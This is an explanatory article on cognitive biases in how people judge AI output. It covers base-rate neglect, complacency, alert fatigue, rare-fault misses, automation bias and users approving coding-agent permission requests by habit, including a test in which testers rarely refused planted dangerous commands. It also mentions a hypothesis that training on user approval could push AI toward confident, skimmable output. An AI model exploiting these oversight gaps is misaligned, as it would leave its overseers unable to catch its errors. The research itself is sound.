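# Cognitive biases in how people judge AI systems

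## What a cognitive bias is, and three pressures that produce biases

A cognitive bias is a systematic departure of human judgment from a stated standard, such as accuracy or the rules of probability. Psychologists have studied these departures for decades, mostly by asking people about other people, money, illness and games of chance. People now also judge artificial intelligence (AI) software that reads scans, answers questions, writes programs and drafts letters. A doctor decides whether to believe the software's reading of a scan, an office worker decides whether a summary needs checking, and a legislator decides how dangerous the technology is. They have limited time and attention, and few know how the system produces its answers, so they rely on shortcuts.

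Psychologists call such a shortcut a heuristic. It saves effort and usually works, but leads to errors in predictable conditions. In the influential paper *Judgment under uncertainty*, Tversky and Kahneman (1974) gave the example of people judging an object's distance partly by how sharply they see it. This rule has some validity because distant things do look blurrier. But people overestimate distances in haze and underestimate them on very clear days, so anyone who knows the rule can predict the direction of the error from the weather.

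One of their experiments shows how a shortcut can produce a bias. Participants read short personality sketches, supposedly drawn at random from a group of 100 engineers and lawyers, and judged how likely each person was to be an engineer. Some participants believed that the group held 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, and others believed the reverse. A given sketch is equally informative in both conditions, so the odds that the person is an engineer should differ between them by a factor of (0.7/0.3)², or about 5.4, but the answers hardly differed. Participants asked themselves whether the person sounded like an engineer and ignored the base rate, which is how common something is before you consider the details of a particular case. After reading only that a man called Dick was thirty, married, able and well liked, they put the chance that he was an engineer at one half in both conditions. When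 they had no sketch, they used the base rate correctly.

Calling this a bias requires a standard for the right answer. Here the standard is Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (Von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) gives a common medical example, in which a mammogram detects 80% of breast cancers and correctly clears 90% of healthy women, in a population where 1% have the disease. Of 1,000 women, 10 have cancer and 8 of them test positive, but so do 99 of the 990 healthy women. A woman who tests positive therefore has a 7% to 8% chance of having cancer, but many physicians wrongly answer 80%.

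The right standard is not always easy to choose. Suppose a system is right 95 times in 100, and a clerk who cannot check its output accepts one of the five wrong answers. The clerk made an error if the standard is the truth, but not if the standard is the best policy available to the clerk. Published definitions differ on which standard to use. *Human biases and remedies in AI safety and alignment contexts* (Roy-Stang and Davies, 2025) adopts a definition that compares human judgment with objective reality, while *BIASeD* (Gulati, Lozano and colleagues, 2022) defines a bias as a deviation from rationality.

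### Benson's sorting of the list

Lists of biases have grown too long to remember. *Understanding, Mitigating, and Leveraging Cognitive Biases to Calibrate Trust* (Pareek, Boonprakong and colleagues, 2026) counts over 180, and Roy-Stang and Davies count over 200. Buster Benson, a senior product manager at the software company Slack according to RealKM Magazine (2016), had consulted Wikipedia's list for years but remembered little of it. In 2016 he regrouped the entries by the problem each bias helps a person solve. His *You are almost definitely not living in reality* lists four problems: too much information, not enough meaning, the need to act fast, and what to remember. RealKM Magazine's *Simplified cognitive bias cheat sheet* (2017) still listed four. By 2019, Benson's *Cognitive Biases* listed three, and memory was no longer a separate heading.

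Each of the three pressures leads people to take a shortcut that can cause errors. People can't attend to everything, so they notice what is fresh in memory, odd, new or in line with their beliefs, and miss some things that matter. The information they do notice is incomplete and confusing, so they fill the gaps with stories, stereotypes and guesses, and sometimes see things that aren't there. They also never have enough time, so they jump to conclusions and act on them, which can lead to unfair, self-serving or bad decisions. For example, a reviewer who has to approve four hundred AI-written answers before lunch is under all three pressures. The reviewer skims the answers, mistakes a confident tone for knowledge, and rushes to approve the last fifty before noon.

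Benson's chart is a memory aid. Benson built it by sorting the biases on a Wikipedia page, not by experiment, and it yields no prediction that an experiment could refute. *There Is More to Behavioral Economics Than Biases and Fallacies*, published in Behavioral Scientist, argues that the field as a whole has no robust hierarchy of biases and no theory that connects them, so researchers who find an odd effect just name another bias. AI researchers still use the chart. Pareek and colleagues urged participants in a 2026 workshop to map biases onto its four clusters, and von Felten (2025), in *Beyond Isolation*, proposed adding the forms that each bias takes when an AI helps with a decision.

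Gulati and colleagues refuse to sort biases by cause, on the ground that psychology has no widely accepted theory of where they come from. They follow a person from perceiving to deciding and sort by stage, with four biases at each:

- presentation, or how information reaches a person (for example the framing effect, in which wording alone changes how people value a statement)
- interpretation (neglect of base rates, the gambler's fallacy)
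- value attribution (the halo effect, in which one good quality colours the view of the rest)
- recall (false memories, and better memory for the start and end of a list)
- decision (the status quo bias, a preference for leaving things as they are)

The two schemes classify some biases differently. Benson's 2016 version puts the conjunction fallacy (judging two things together to be more likely than one of them alone) under the need to act fast, and base-rate neglect under too much information. Gulati and colleagues put both under interpretation. For a designer, Gulati's stages are more useful for deciding when to intervene in an exchange, while Benson's pressures are more useful for deciding what to change: how much people have to check, how well they understand it, or how long they have. Both schemes cover biases that experimenters found in people's dealings with other people, animals and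 objects. Gulati and colleagues warn that in 2022 it was unclear whether the same biases appear when people deal with AI, and how strongly.

### How good the evidence is

That warning matters for the fullest application of the list to AI safety, the field that tries to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. Roy-Stang and Davies gathered candidate biases from reviews of bias in project management and organisational change, a public catalogue, and an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky on judging catastrophic risks. They dropped those with weak evidence or no convincing example, which left about twenty. They describe how each might distort the public's picture of AI and its dangers, and the decisions of developers and policymakers.

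Anchoring is staying too close to the first answer or number one has seen. Roy-Stang and Davies suggest that if a respected researcher predicts the automation of all jobs in five to seven years, other researchers will give estimates nearer to that figure than they otherwise would. Anchoring itself has solid laboratory support, but this effect on AI forecasts is a prediction, which they list among the things worth testing. They also sketch an experiment on the illusion of control, in which people play a game with an AI that follows instructions 100%, 90% or 80% of the time and then rate how much control they had. They do not report having run it. They acknowledge that some biases go by several names, that the mental processes behind them are unclear, and that no scientific classification exists.

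The quality of the evidence also varies widely between biases. Roy-Stang and Davies include priming, the influence of something a person has just encountered on later thoughts. They consider it well supported for related words but controversial for social behaviour, and replication results support those doubts about social behaviour. *Evaluating the Replicability of Social Priming Studies* collected 70 close replications of 49 findings. The effect was smaller than in the original study in 94% of them, and only 17%, or about twelve, gave a statistically significant result in the original direction. Twelve of the 18 replications whose team included an original author produced a significant effect, so independent teams can have had almost no success. A claim that a headline "primes" people for or against AI therefore has much weaker evidence behind it than a claim about anchoring.

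Poor replication is a problem for particular biases, but the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer criticizes the search for biases in general. His paper *The Bias Bias in Behavioral Economics* (2018) argues that researchers see systematic error where there is only random error, or no error at all. For example, most people think that heads-heads-tails is more likely to turn up than heads-heads-heads. Psychologists called this a fallacy because the two are equally likely in exactly three flips. But of the sixteen possible sequences of four flips, four contain heads-heads-tails and only three contain heads-heads-heads. Over twenty flips, three heads followed by a tail appears at least once in about 75% of cases, and four heads in a row in only about 50%. People who have watched finite runs of chance have learned something true, and researchers judged them by the wrong standard.

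Random error can also look like bias. In a classic study, 39 students estimated the yearly deaths from 41 causes and seemed to overestimate rare causes and underestimate common ones. Gigerenzer points out that any noisy set of estimates produces this pattern. When a later team repeated the study and predicted the true figures from the guesses, instead of the guesses from the true figures, the opposite "bias" appeared. Some biases are also easier to correct than optical illusions. Only 21% of 160 gynaecologists could work out what a positive mammogram means from percentages, but 87% could after training in counting cases, as in the example of 1,000 women above. Gigerenzer also finds little evidence that laboratory biases harm people's health, wealth or happiness, though he grants that missing evidence of harm does not prove there is none. *The rationality wars*, a later reflection, repeats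 the conclusion that many so-called biases are functional in the real world.

The objection is weaker where the right answer is known. If a radiologist accepts a false reading, we can call it an error without a theory of rationality. The point about noise still applies fully to judgments of AI. Someone who accepts a few wrong answers and rejects about as many right ones may only be careless. To establish bias, one has to show that the errors lean in one direction. Where nobody knows the right answer, as with the probability of an AI catastrophe, one has to argue for a standard of judgment before an experiment can show bias.

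### Accepting and rejecting what an AI produces

For a single piece of AI output, the standard is simply that a person should accept it if it is right and reject it if it is wrong.

| | The person accepts the output | The person rejects or ignores the output |
|---|---|---|
| The AI is right | Appropriate reliance | Underreliance |
| The AI is wrong | Overreliance: a commission error if the person acts on wrong advice, an omission error if the person misses a problem because the system did not flag it | Appropriate rejection |

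Omission errors belong in the table because the absence of an alarm is also an output. If a monitoring system raises no alarm about a failing pump, an operator who looks no further has taken the lack of an alarm to mean that nothing is wrong.

Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, define over- and underreliance in the same way, and insist on separating reliance, which is behaviour, from trust, which is an attitude. A person may have to use a system they distrust, or may trust one highly without ever having judged its advice case by case, so questionnaires about trust cannot fill in the table. The 22 experiments in their review measured behaviour, but 20 of them used novices, so researchers know much more about lay people than about professionals.

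Knowing how often someone follows an AI isn't enough to fill in the table either. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives an example in which an AI is right in six cases out of nine and a person follows it in six of the nine, a reliance rate of 66.7%. The pair's accuracy is 100% if the person follows the six right answers and corrects the three wrong ones, but only 33.3% if the person overrides three of the right answers and follows all three wrong ones.

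Counting only the errors a person catches is just as misleading, because someone who rejects everything catches every error. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) therefore recommends that tests of AI use measure both whether people catch errors and whether they leave correct output alone.

Von Felten and colleagues use a procedure that does both. Participants give their own answer, see the AI's, and may then revise. The procedure excludes cases where the first answer matches the AI's, because nobody can tell whether the person relied on the AI or merely thought the same. From the remaining cases, it calculates how often people switched when they were initially wrong and the AI was right, and how often they kept their answer when they were initially right and the AI was wrong. Both fractions should equal 1. This defines overreliance more strictly than the table above,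 because it doesn't count cases where the person would have been wrong without the AI.

The same people can trust AI too much in some cases and too little in others. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, a 2026 study of a question-answering game, teams played with two AI helpers. They missed 3.9% of the opportunities for help, and the AIs misled them in 1.7% of the cases where they had begun with the right answer. When both AIs gave the same wrong answer, the rate at which teams were misled rose above 10%. The balance between the two errors depends on the situation, so a study of one setting can't easily show that people in general trust AI too much or too little.

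### Why AI is hard to judge

To rely on a system well, a person needs to be calibrated, meaning that their confidence in the system matches how often it is right. People have long practice calibrating their confidence in one another, but some of what they have learned misleads them about machines.

Ability is one example. Someone who can solve the hard problems in a subject can nearly always solve the easy ones, but an AI system may be excellent at one kind of case and poor at a similar kind, with no visible sign of where its ability changes. Von Felten and colleagues tested a simple version of this in an online study, in which 46 lay participants used an AI to help sort fictitious patients into colds, influenza and dengue fever. One version of the AI had learned from balanced data, and the other from data with too many dengue cases, which makes a system more likely to diagnose dengue. Participants'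 reliance on the balanced version became more appropriate over time. The unbalanced version disrupted this improvement and worsened participants' neglect of how rare dengue is. The study was small and the patients were invented, but it suggests that the pattern of a system's errors matters as well as their number.

Fluency is another. In conversation, hesitation and clumsy wording suggest that a speaker is unsure. Pareek and colleagues note that older systems gave terse predictions, while current ones answer in fluent, persuasive and seemingly confident prose. A wrong answer can read as smoothly as a right one, without the usual signs of doubt. The researchers suspect that this makes people defer more to sources that sound authoritative, but they present this as a question for research, not a finding.

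AI systems also change faster than people's opinions of them. A user who found a serious fault in spring may still avoid the tool in autumn, long after its developers fixed the fault. Another user who found no faults may never learn that an update has changed the tool's behaviour. Published experiments also become outdated in this way. Their findings about people may still hold, but the error rates apply only to the systems tested.

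### The main biases, by pressure

The next table sorts the biases that matter most for judging AI. For biases in Benson's 2016 lists, the main pressure is the one Benson gave. Complacency, algorithm aversion and scope neglect are not in those lists, so this report assigns their main pressures by the same reasoning, which it also uses to fill in the whole last column.

| Bias | What the person does | Main pressure | Also fits |
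|---|---|---|---|
| Complacency | Checks an automated system less often than its real error rate and the stakes warrant | Too much information | Too little time |
| Availability heuristic | Judges how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind | Too much information | Too little meaning |
| Base-rate neglect | Gives too little weight to how often something happens in general | Too much information | Too little meaning |
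| Confirmation bias | Looks for and notices evidence that fits existing beliefs | Too much information | Too little meaning |
| Anchoring | Stays too close to the first answer or number | Too much information | Too little time |
| Automation bias | Favours automated output over contrary evidence or their own correct judgment | Too little meaning | Both others |
| Anthropomorphism | Reads human thoughts, feelings or motives into a machine | Too little meaning | |
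| Halo effect | Lets one good quality colour the view of the rest | Too little meaning | Too little time |
| Algorithm aversion | Avoids an algorithm's advice although it is at least as good as the alternative, often after seeing it err | Too little meaning | Too much information |
| Scope neglect | Responds much the same to harms of very different size | Too little meaning | Too much information |
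| Overconfidence | Is surer of a judgment than its accuracy warrants | Too little time | Too little meaning |
| Sunk-cost fallacy | Carries on because of what they have already invested | Too little time | |
| Status quo bias | Prefers to leave things as they are | Too little time | Too much information |

Each of the three pressures can produce automation bias. An operator with forty screens has no attention left to check a second source. A newcomer who doesn't understand how the system works may assume that computers do not make mistakes. Someone with a deadline takes the answer the system has already given. Finding overreliance in an experiment is not enough to identify which of these happened, and the remedies differ. The operator would need fewer screens, the newcomer a better explanation, and the person with a deadline more time.

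## Too much to check: how overload lets errors through

AI systems can produce work faster than people can check it, and programmers were among the first to face the problem. In most software companies, a programmer submits each change as a pull request, which a colleague reads and approves before it enters the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized company. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set a goal of doubling each engineer's pull requests with AI. The average developer submitted 21 a month in early 2025 and 44 in April 2026. The company's total number of pull requests tripled, but the number of reviewers grew by only half, so each reviewer had about twice as much to check.

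Reviewers with a fixed number of hours can respond to overload in four ways, and the company's records suggest that its reviewers used all of them. They can review only some changes, and the share that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. They can skim, and the share on which a human reviewer commented fell from about 39% to 21%. They can look closely only where an automatic checker has found something, and automated reviews rose from about 19% of changes to 84%. Or they can approve by habit. The median reviewer commented on about three changes a month throughout, while that reviewer's approvals without comment roughly doubled. A good change may need no comment, so an approval without one doesn't prove that nobody read the code. But if reviewers had kept reading as closely as before, they should have commented on more changes as their approvals increased.

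Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, found something similar in 224 organisations that publish AI code openly. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, the median regular contributor's output of code rose by 183%. Human comments per thousand changed lines fell to 46% of their earlier rate for changes with no sign of AI use, and to 36% for changes with such signs. As a crude estimate, these figures suggest that nearly three times as much code drew about as many comments as before, or slightly more. Human reviewers still looked at about 80% of the changes without signs of AI use, so the drop came mostly from reviewers writing less about each line. For accounts that use automation to submit hundreds of changes, the share reviewed by a human fell below 30%. AI may also write longer code for the same job, which would lower the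 comment rate even if reviewers were just as careful. Bodkin and colleagues call the decline only suggestive of reduced attention.

In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), developers reported fatigue and shallow or skipped reviews. Those who had adopted AI reviewers found it no easier to keep up than those who hadn't.

### An illustrative calculation

A hypothetical example can show why missed faults increase faster than the number of changes to review. Suppose a reviewer who spends t minutes on a faulty change has a 1 − exp(−t/5) chance of catching the fault, which is 63% at five minutes and 86% at ten. The reviewer divides 480 minutes a day equally among the changes, 1% of which are faulty.

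| Changes per day | Minutes for each | Chance of missing a fault | Faults arriving per day | Faults caught | Faults that slip through |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 12 | 9% | 0.4 | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| 80 | 6 | 30% | 0.8 | 0.56 | 0.24 |
| 400 | 1.2 | 79% | 4 | 0.85 | 3.1 |

When the volume of changes rises tenfold, nearly ninety times as many faults get past the reviewer, because ten times as many arrive and each is almost nine times as likely to be missed. The reviewer still catches more than twice as many faults a day as before, so someone who counts only the catches would conclude that review is working better than ever. Under this formula, the reviewer can never catch more than 0.96 faults a day, however many changes arrive, so nearly all additional faults reach the product.

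The reviewer's strategy also matters. Suppose the reviewer facing 400 changes reads 40 of them for twelve minutes each and approves the rest unread. About 3.6 faults slip through, which is worse than skimming all 400 for 1.2 minutes each, because the formula makes the first minute on each change the most productive. That assumption may be unrealistic. If a reviewer needs three minutes to understand a change before seeing any fault in it, skimming catches nothing, and reading a sample is better. Flags help more than either strategy. If an automatic checker flags 40 changes that contain 80% of the faults, and the reviewer reads only those, about 1.1 faults slip through. Of these, 0.8 are omission errors, which careful reading can't catch because they are in changes the reviewer never opened.

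### Complacency

The calculation assumes that reviewers divide their time equally and stay alert all day. In practice, people have other work to do, so they may check a machine less often than they should. Parasuraman and Manzey's *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experiments, explains this complacency by how people divide their attention, though the word suggests laziness. Complacency appears when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention.

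Suppose a pilot steers by hand while an automatic system monitors the engine. Steering needs a response every few seconds, and neglecting it has immediate consequences. The engine monitor requires no action while it works, so the pilot checks it less often. When nothing goes wrong, checking seems even less necessary. When the monitor finally fails, the pilot is busy steering. A programmer who has to write their own code and approve an agent's changes is in much the same position, although the experiments behind this account mostly concerned cockpits and control rooms.

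Neville Moray, a psychologist who studied how people supervise machines, objected that many of these experiments could not show complacency because they counted the failures people missed. Someone who checks as often as they should will also miss some failures, since checking takes time and a reliable system needs little checking. A supervisor who reads a random tenth of the outputs will miss about nine faults in ten, but that can still be the best policy, depending on how long a check takes and how much harm a fault would do. To prove complacency, researchers have to work out how often a person should check and then measure how often they do.

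Moray's reply is logically correct and applies to much of the evidence about AI, but it justifies sparse checking only where people know how reliable the system is. Someone who rarely checks also learns little about reliability. The argument therefore works better for an engine monitor with years of failure records than for an AI product that changes every few months.

### Alert fatigue

Flags meant to direct attention also use some of it. Hospital software warns clinicians about drug interactions and reminds them of overdue tests, and clinicians override between 49% and 96% of such alerts. The usual explanation is alert fatigue, which covers both overload, in which alerts arrive faster than a person can pick out the useful ones, and desensitization, in which a person gradually stops responding to a familiar alert. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*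 (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) examined the records of 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York for signs of each process. The clinicians had received about 1.27 million reminders and 326,000 drug alerts over three and a half years.

The typical clinician in the study accepted 19% of the reminders and almost none of the drug alerts. Acceptance of reminders was 30% lower for each additional reminder per visit, and 10% lower for each rise of five percentage points in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient in the same year. The number of patients or visits made no difference. Six newly introduced reminders kept their effect over the following months, whereas desensitization would predict a decline. Low acceptance therefore seems to come more from the quantity and repetitiveness of the alerts than from general busyness or fading novelty. The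 study compared clinicians with one another and did not experimentally vary the alerts, so other differences between the clinicians may explain part of the result. It also did not judge which overrides were mistakes, and many overrides are justified.

The pattern is common in hospitals. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* reviewed 48 studies of alerts from devices that patients wear. The effects were mainly negative in 30 and positive in 14. Staff ignored alarms, including some that could have signalled a patient's decline, and sometimes switched them off. One clinician interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* reported no fatigue because the system's alerts were so poor that nobody relied on them, so a lack of complaints doesn't prove that alerts are working. AI reviewers that comment on most code changes could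 tire programmers in the same way, especially if the comments are repetitive, but the hospital studies did not test that.

### Rare faults

People also miss faults because faults are rare. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to search images for a target. When they reduced the share of images containing a target from 50% to 1%, the miss rate rose from 7% to 30%, as *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* recounts. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect, and it appears to be even stronger for extremely rare targets. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a search game with 78 illegal items. Players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

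Professionals are affected too. In Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe's *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, expert readers of mammograms missed 30% of a set of cancers in ordinary clinical work, where cancer is rare, but only 12% of the same cancers when the images included many cancers.

When targets are rare, people look at fewer objects in each image, decide sooner that nothing is there, and want stronger evidence before they report a target, according to eye-tracking research described in *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*. These changes may explain why people miss rare targets, and people also raise fewer false alarms. Lost concentration may also contribute, as Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) conclude from an experiment with 60 people in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*. Haste alone is an unlikely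 cause, because Wolfe's team found that making people respond more slowly did not help them find rare targets. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, which notes this result, adds that having people search in pairs did not help either.

*Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* did not find this effect in a medical search task, even among novices, perhaps because the task was fairly easy.

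If the effect carries over to reading AI output, improving a system makes each remaining fault harder to catch. At Wolfe's two miss rates, reviewers checking 1,000 outputs would miss 35 of the 500 faults if half the outputs were faulty, and 3 of the 10 if 1% were. The better system produces one-fiftieth as many faults, but about one-twelfth as many reach the user. This extrapolates from pictures to text and code, where reviewers have to understand a fault as well as see it.

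### When correcting takes effort

A person can notice that something looks wrong and still let it pass because correcting it means extra work. The International AI Safety Report 2026, an expert review of research on advanced AI, describes an experiment in which 2,784 people corrected fewer errors when correcting them took effort. The original study, *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), is more complicated than that summary. It asked online workers to check greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. The researchers had prepared the figures themselves and planted the errors. Each worker checked ten figures, but only the last seven counted towards the results, and four of those were wrong. Some workers only had to mark a figure as incorrect, while the others also had to find and enter the right one.

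Workers who had to enter the right figure marked fewer figures as incorrect. The extra work made them more willing to accept whatever they saw, so they let more errors stand (more overreliance) but also rejected fewer correct figures (less underreliance). The two changes roughly cancelled out. Their accuracy was 68%, against 66% for the others, and this small difference disappeared when the researchers accounted for workers' characteristics and the time they spent.

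They cancelled out because more than half of the seven figures were wrong. In a workplace where 1% of outputs are wrong, someone who accepts everything is 99% accurate but catches no errors. Making errors tedious to report could raise measured accuracy there while letting more of them through.

Offering a bonus to the most accurate tenth of workers did not improve accuracy, and neither did showing workers three wrong figures at the start to put them on guard. Workers with a favourable view of AI let more errors stand than sceptics did, but the kind of error mattered far more. Workers caught 82% of mistyped numbers and about 77% of numbers taken from the wrong row or column, but only 31% of errors that required an understanding of the reporting rules. More time or better incentives can't do much to help reviewers who don't know what a correct answer looks like.

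### Approving what AI agents do

An AI agent is a program that carries out a task in many steps, such as editing files and running commands, and often asks its user for permission along the way, so the user has to judge the steps as well as the result. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that the way companies design agents weakens the human oversight that agents depend on. An agent produces plans, commands and notes on its reasoning faster than anyone can read them, and it makes so many requests that the user begins to approve them without reading. The user also does less of the underlying work, so their skill and their understanding of the task decline, and they become worse at judging later requests. The argument extends Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 "irony of automation", the idea that the more a machine does, the less prepared its operator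 is to step in when it fails.

Mitchell and colleagues add that developers often train AI systems on signs of user approval. They argue that if tired users approve whatever is confident and easy to skim, training could produce more confident, skimmable output, which would further tire the users judging it.

Mitchell and colleagues give two reasons to doubt that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. A search engine only returns pages for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise while a long plan is already under way. Agents may also be changing faster than people can adapt. The second reason is stronger, since people do learn to supervise machines that act, such as aircraft autopilots. There is good evidence for the overall argument's claim that people approve by habit. The evidence that using agents erodes skill is thinner and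 comes partly from users' own reports, and the training loop is a hypothesis.

The largest published figures on approval come from Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* acknowledges that constant requests lead to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. According to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of the agent's requests for permission. Moray's point applies here because most commands are harmless, so even a perfectly careful user would approve nearly all of them. But users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents, which suggests that they examine a plan more closely than a single command.

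Anthropic hired 1,053 testers, who knew only that they were in a coding study, and once in each session replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 of them, or 13.6%, refused it. The testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. They had less to lose in a test environment than on their own projects. Those who saw the command late may also have differed from those who saw it early, for instance by working faster, so fatigue may not explain the whole decline. Anthropic published the figures to justify replacing most permission requests with an automatic check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. Even so, a refusal rate this low is hard to explain as a sensible choice to check only some requests, because the testers had the command in front of them and only had to read it.

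Some users have stopped checking altogether. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions begin with permission requests switched off.

An October 2026 experiment suggests that fewer interruptions would not solve everything. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six short programming tasks with an AI agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others it contained a fault that made an automatic check fail, and in the remaining two it contained a silent fault that the check did not detect. The researchers had told participants that the check covered only basic functions. Before handing in the code, participants could read it, run it on their own examples or question the agent.

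Participants found and repaired the silent fault in 28 of 71 cases. In 34 of the 43 failures, they still rated their confidence in their work at 4 or 5 out of 5. In 65 of the 71 cases they did more than trust the check, but often what they did could not have revealed the fault. For example, one program was supposed to subtract refunds from a customer's bill but ignored them. Running the supplied example again would not expose this, and neither would a test with a cancelled charge. A test with a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. In 35 cases participants produced evidence that could expose the fault, but they misread it in five of these.

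Repair rates ranged from 8% to 75% depending on the task. Advanced programmers repaired 57% of the silent faults, and beginners repaired 17%. Participants spent nearly twice as long on the tasks where they recognised the fault, although some of that time must have gone into fixing it.

A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. Participants repaired 12 of 24 silent faults that came directly after a failed check, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain. Its direction fits the attention account of complacency, in which each success makes the next check seem less necessary.

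### Output doubled but reversions did not

Reviewers checked less at the company that He and colleagues studied, but the share of pull requests that undid earlier changes fell slightly as output doubled. Developers can make these reversions when a change breaks something, so a rise would have suggested that more faults were getting through. Reviewers also did not treat AI-written code more casually than other code. Changes labelled as AI-written drew about 9% more human comments than other changes by the same author, after adjustment for size and month, and took about 20% longer to get from first human review into the product.

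This is evidence against the simplest version of the overload explanation. In the illustrative calculation, going from 40 to 80 changes a day increases the number of missed faults more than sixfold. A rise close to that size in serious, obvious faults would probably have led to more reversions.

But a reversion happens only when someone notices a fault, traces it to a particular change and undoes that change instead of writing a repair. Undiscovered security holes don't lead to reversions, and neither does code that works today but will be hard to maintain. People find some faults by reading code, and at this company they were reading less of it. Although the share of reversions held steady, reversions per developer rose about 1.4 times, while all pull requests rose 1.8 times. Bug fixes per developer rose 2.6 times. He and colleagues could not tell whether these fixes repaired old faults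 or new ones, though developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. They conclude that quality did not drop suddenly, but that they cannot rule out slower damage.

Several explanations fit these results. The automated reviewers may have caught what people used to catch, or the AI may have introduced fewer faults per change than the developers did. Human review may also never have stopped many of the faults that lead to reversions, in which case the company lost little by cutting back on it. Researchers would need records of incidents and of faults that surfaced months later to choose between these explanations.

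## Why people accept wrong answers from AI

People miss errors in AI work they never look at, but they also accept wrong answers they have looked at, sometimes after reaching the right answer themselves. This is called automation bias, and it can have several causes at once. Suppose a radiologist opens a scan that software has already labelled benign. The radiologist's own verdict may stay too close to that label, which is anchoring. The radiologist may also see less need to pull up last year's scan, which might contradict the label, because an answer is already on the screen. Because the hospital chose the software for its accuracy, the radiologist may give the label more weight than they would give a student's guess.

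### A monitor that was sometimes wrong

Researchers first described automation bias in aviation. *Does automation bias decision-making* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people doing a simulated flight task with and without a computer aid. According to *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, eighty students had to keep a moving target centred with a joystick and press a button whenever their aircraft passed a marker on a map or a gauge went into the red. Half of them had an automatic monitor that announced these events and told them what to do. The researchers warned this half that the monitor could make mistakes, and said that the gauges and the map were always right.

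The monitor gave a correct instruction for 88 of the 100 events, no instruction for six and a wrong instruction for six. The table shows the average number of events that students handled correctly. For the six events without an instruction, any response counted as correct, because it showed that the student had noticed the event. The last figure for unaided students is calculated from their total.

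| What the monitor did | Events | Handled with the monitor | Handled without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave a correct instruction | 88 | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Gave no instruction | 6 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| Gave a wrong instruction | 6 | 2.1 | about 6 |
| All events | 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The students with the monitor did better overall, although Aviation Today's *safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) took the experiment as a warning about cockpit design. Compared with students without the monitor, they handled about 11 more events correctly when it was right and about six fewer when it failed. Nearly all the harm occurred in the few events where a person was supposed to make up for the machine's mistakes.

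Students thought that about 82% of the monitor's instructions were correct, when the true figure was 94%, so blind faith doesn't explain their errors. Students with the monitor tracked the target no better than those without it and found the session just as difficult, so saving effort for the joystick doesn't explain the errors well either. Students who agreed that the monitor let them offload responsibility followed more of its wrong instructions, with a correlation of 0.66. That figure comes from 39 students who answered a questionnaire afterwards, so it can't establish a cause. In a second experiment, pairs of students followed about as many wrong instructions as students working alone.

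The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives two reasons why people follow wrong advice from automated systems. They may overlook signs of an error, or they may think the system's judgment is better than their own. Skitka tried to separate similar explanations by asking 70 other students which engine they would shut down in an emergency where an aircraft's computer indicated that engine 1 was on fire, while the gauges indicated that engine 2 was failing. Skitka told the students how reliable each source was and varied those figures over 18 versions of the question.

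The students mostly chose the more reliable source. Their average was 0.01 on a scale from −1 (always follow the gauges) to +1 (always follow the computer). The average was −0.01 on a similar question about a car's warning system. Skitka concluded that students in the flight task had probably followed wrong instructions because they didn't look at the gauges, not because they looked and dismissed them. If so, they erred because the computer's answer ended their search for evidence. But a written question that states the odds is much easier to judge than a moving display, and few AI products come with a trustworthy reliability figure for the case at hand.

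### Counting the answers people change

Researchers can isolate the AI's influence by recording people's answers before and after they see the AI's answer, as von Felten and colleagues did, and counting the correct first answers that became wrong after wrong advice. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a study of radiography, similarly defines automation bias as changing one's mind to a less correct response because of a computer's intervention.

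In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) tested 28 pathology experts. Each expert estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of tissue, then repeated the task two weeks later with a prediction from an AI. The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, a threshold that matters for one kind of DNA test. In 67 of the 560 assisted estimates, experts crossed that threshold to agree with the AI. They corrected an error in 29 of these cases and abandoned a correct judgment in 38, or about 7% of all assisted estimates. Even so, the AI brought the experts' estimates closer to the true percentage on average.

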